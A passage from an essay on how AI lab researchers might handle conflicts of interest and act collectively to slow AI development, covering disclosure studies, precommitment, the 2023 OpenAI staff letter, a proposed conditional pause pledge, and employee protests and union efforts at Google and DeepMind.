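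Other experiments have found benefits from disclosing conflicts of interest. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of these experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. At an AI lab it would not be clear, since a researcher who says her work changes little may believe it and may be right. A listener who hears about her shares in the lab still does not know how much to adjust for them.

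Disclosure seems to help when people can get rid of their conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided having one if they had the choice. A researcher can reduce her stake by selling shares when the company allows it, or by saving enough to leave, as Joe Carlsmith planned to do. It is better to do this early, because a bias can persist after the incentive that caused it is gone.

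### Setting the standard first

The advisers choosing between investments were less biased if they learned late what they stood to gain, and Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues found the same for the lawsuit negotiators in 1995. Of the pairs who knew which side they were on before reading the documents, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who found out afterwards.

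Hanna can't forget which side she is on, but she can decide what would count as a good reason before she knows which conclusion it supports. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in 2005 by asking participants to evaluate a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one of them streetwise and the other well educated. Participants tended to decide that the job needed whichever quality the man had. When they had to rate the importance of each quality before learning who the applicants were, they no longer favoured the man. The study was about sex discrimination rather than self-interest, but the participants adjusted a vague standard to reach a conclusion they liked, and Hanna could do the same with her own standard, which is even vaguer.

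Hanna could write down today that she will stop doing capabilities work if her middle estimate exceeds some number of minutes, or if the lab drops a particular safety commitment. Someone who hasn't joined yet could set conditions like these before the recruiter mentions pay. This won't improve the estimates, and Hanna could change the conditions once they are met. But if she has shown them to a friend, she will at least have to explain why she changed them.

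### When everyone is right

Even if all 2,000 researchers at Hanna's lab do all of this well, the lab could still go faster than most of them want, like the company of reluctant employees. Better individual reasoning won't fix this, because none of the researchers has made a mistake.

Employees can have much more influence as a group than individually, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down, and more than 700 eventually signed. Within five days, the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

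OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of the signatories, but not 700 of them in a week. By the end, no single signature was decisive, since a threat from 699 people would have worked just as well.

The letter is stronger evidence that researchers can influence their company than that they would use that influence to slow AI down. The signers were asking for the company to carry on as before. They had little to lose by leaving, because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, while staying under the old board put at risk a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. A researcher who refuses to build more capable models can't count on another company to hire her for the same work. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing the board, so the letter may not have determined the outcome alone.

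### A pledge that waits for others

A conditional pledge is meant to give people with a less comfortable cause the same kind of leverage. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, suggests one for lab staff. Each signatory would promise to stop capabilities work for a set number of months if at least a certain number of employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but work only on safety. A website would verify where they worked, keep their names secret until enough people had signed, and publish running totals without identifying the labs.

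Suppose the pledge takes effect once half the capabilities researchers at every frontier lab have signed, and the signers then stop work for six months. The labs can't refill half their posts in that time, so their research output halves. Thomas Kwa's guess about computing power implies that progress would then run at about 68 per cent of its normal speed, so the six months would delay advanced AI by about eight weeks. If a month's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, as in Hanna's first example, the pause would prevent about 15 million expected deaths.

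Each signatory's average share of that delay is about eight times the delay they would cause by stopping alone for six months. Most of the difference comes from r, which falls from 0.95 to nearly zero when half the staff leave together. As with the promise Parfit described, which needed everyone to join, nobody gives up work without effect. Hanna's signature is unlikely to be the one that completes the total, but she gives up very little by signing until the pause is certain to be large.

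A dominant assurance contract, which the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998, goes further by paying the people who signed if the total falls short. Even someone who expects the pledge to fail then has a reason to sign.

If the organiser sets the threshold too low, the remaining staff and their AI agents will fill the gap, and if it is too high, nobody will ever stop. Labs outside the pledge could also catch up during a pause. One reader of the proposal calculated that the less trustworthy companies were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people at xAI to join. An eight-week delay might work without staff from every trailing lab, since a rival three months behind at the start would still be behind at the end. The proposal lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among the labs it would like to include, but says their staff would probably face closer government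 scrutiny and possibly worse consequences than losing their jobs.

Signatories may find it harder to keep the promise than to make it. Once thousands of people have stopped, any one of them can reason that returning to work would hardly shorten the pause. This is the replacement excuse again, and the proposal's main protection against it is publishing the names. Signatories could also lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. When the proposal appeared, it had no organiser, and nobody had worked out how to verify staff without any risk of exposing them.

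### What AI staff have tried

The joint efforts that AI staff have made so far require less of the people who join. *Pacing the Frontier* commits its signatories to nothing. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. That common knowledge could matter a good deal if researchers carry on partly because they expect each other to. A large public count of signatures might also start a norm that makes it less persuasive to argue that anyone who quits would be replaced. But we can't tell from the signatures how many people would stop work if the others did. The pledge's author wants to run a survey first to ask people this.

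Staff have acted more often over military contracts than over extinction. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "stand together" and refuse as well. It had over 450 signatures when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and nearly a thousand when TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Organising across companies made sense because a company that refuses alone can expect a competitor to take the contract. In March more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government, as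 Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

By May Google had a Pentagon deal anyway, and about a thousand people had signed another letter of protest. Google's employees had more success in 2018, when thousands objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Other contractors carried on with the work, so the employees ended Google's part in the project but did not stop it. Google also learned from the protest. It later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and organising there is now harder, according to a source quoted by Fortune (2026).

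Staff at Google DeepMind in London are seeking a more durable arrangement through union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that two unions asked a British government body on 12 November 2026 to order a ballot on recognising them. The company says it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to choose. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) writes that the union would represent 1,200 staff and that they want the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

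A right to refuse would let an employee object without losing the job to someone who will comply. The company would have to find a colleague willing to do the work, and that colleague could also refuse. Each refusal would lower r for the next one, without anyone having to resign.

The staff Steinhorn interviewed describe themselves as hard to replace. They may be right, but saying so also gives their union bargaining power, just as Hanna gets peace of mind from saying the opposite. One of the union's supporters, the research engineer Sofia Liguori, had already resigned over military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She published a clause in DeepMind's contracts that barred researchers for life from disparaging the company, and Steinhorn reports that the company is looking to amend it. DeepMind can presumably fill Liguori's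 post, but if it changes the clause, her resignation will have made it easier for the people who stayed to speak, and so to find out how many of them agree.

The organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. The estimate of an eight-week delay assumes that research output halves when half the researchers stop. If AI agents can do most of the work, the same walkout might delay a lab by only a few days.
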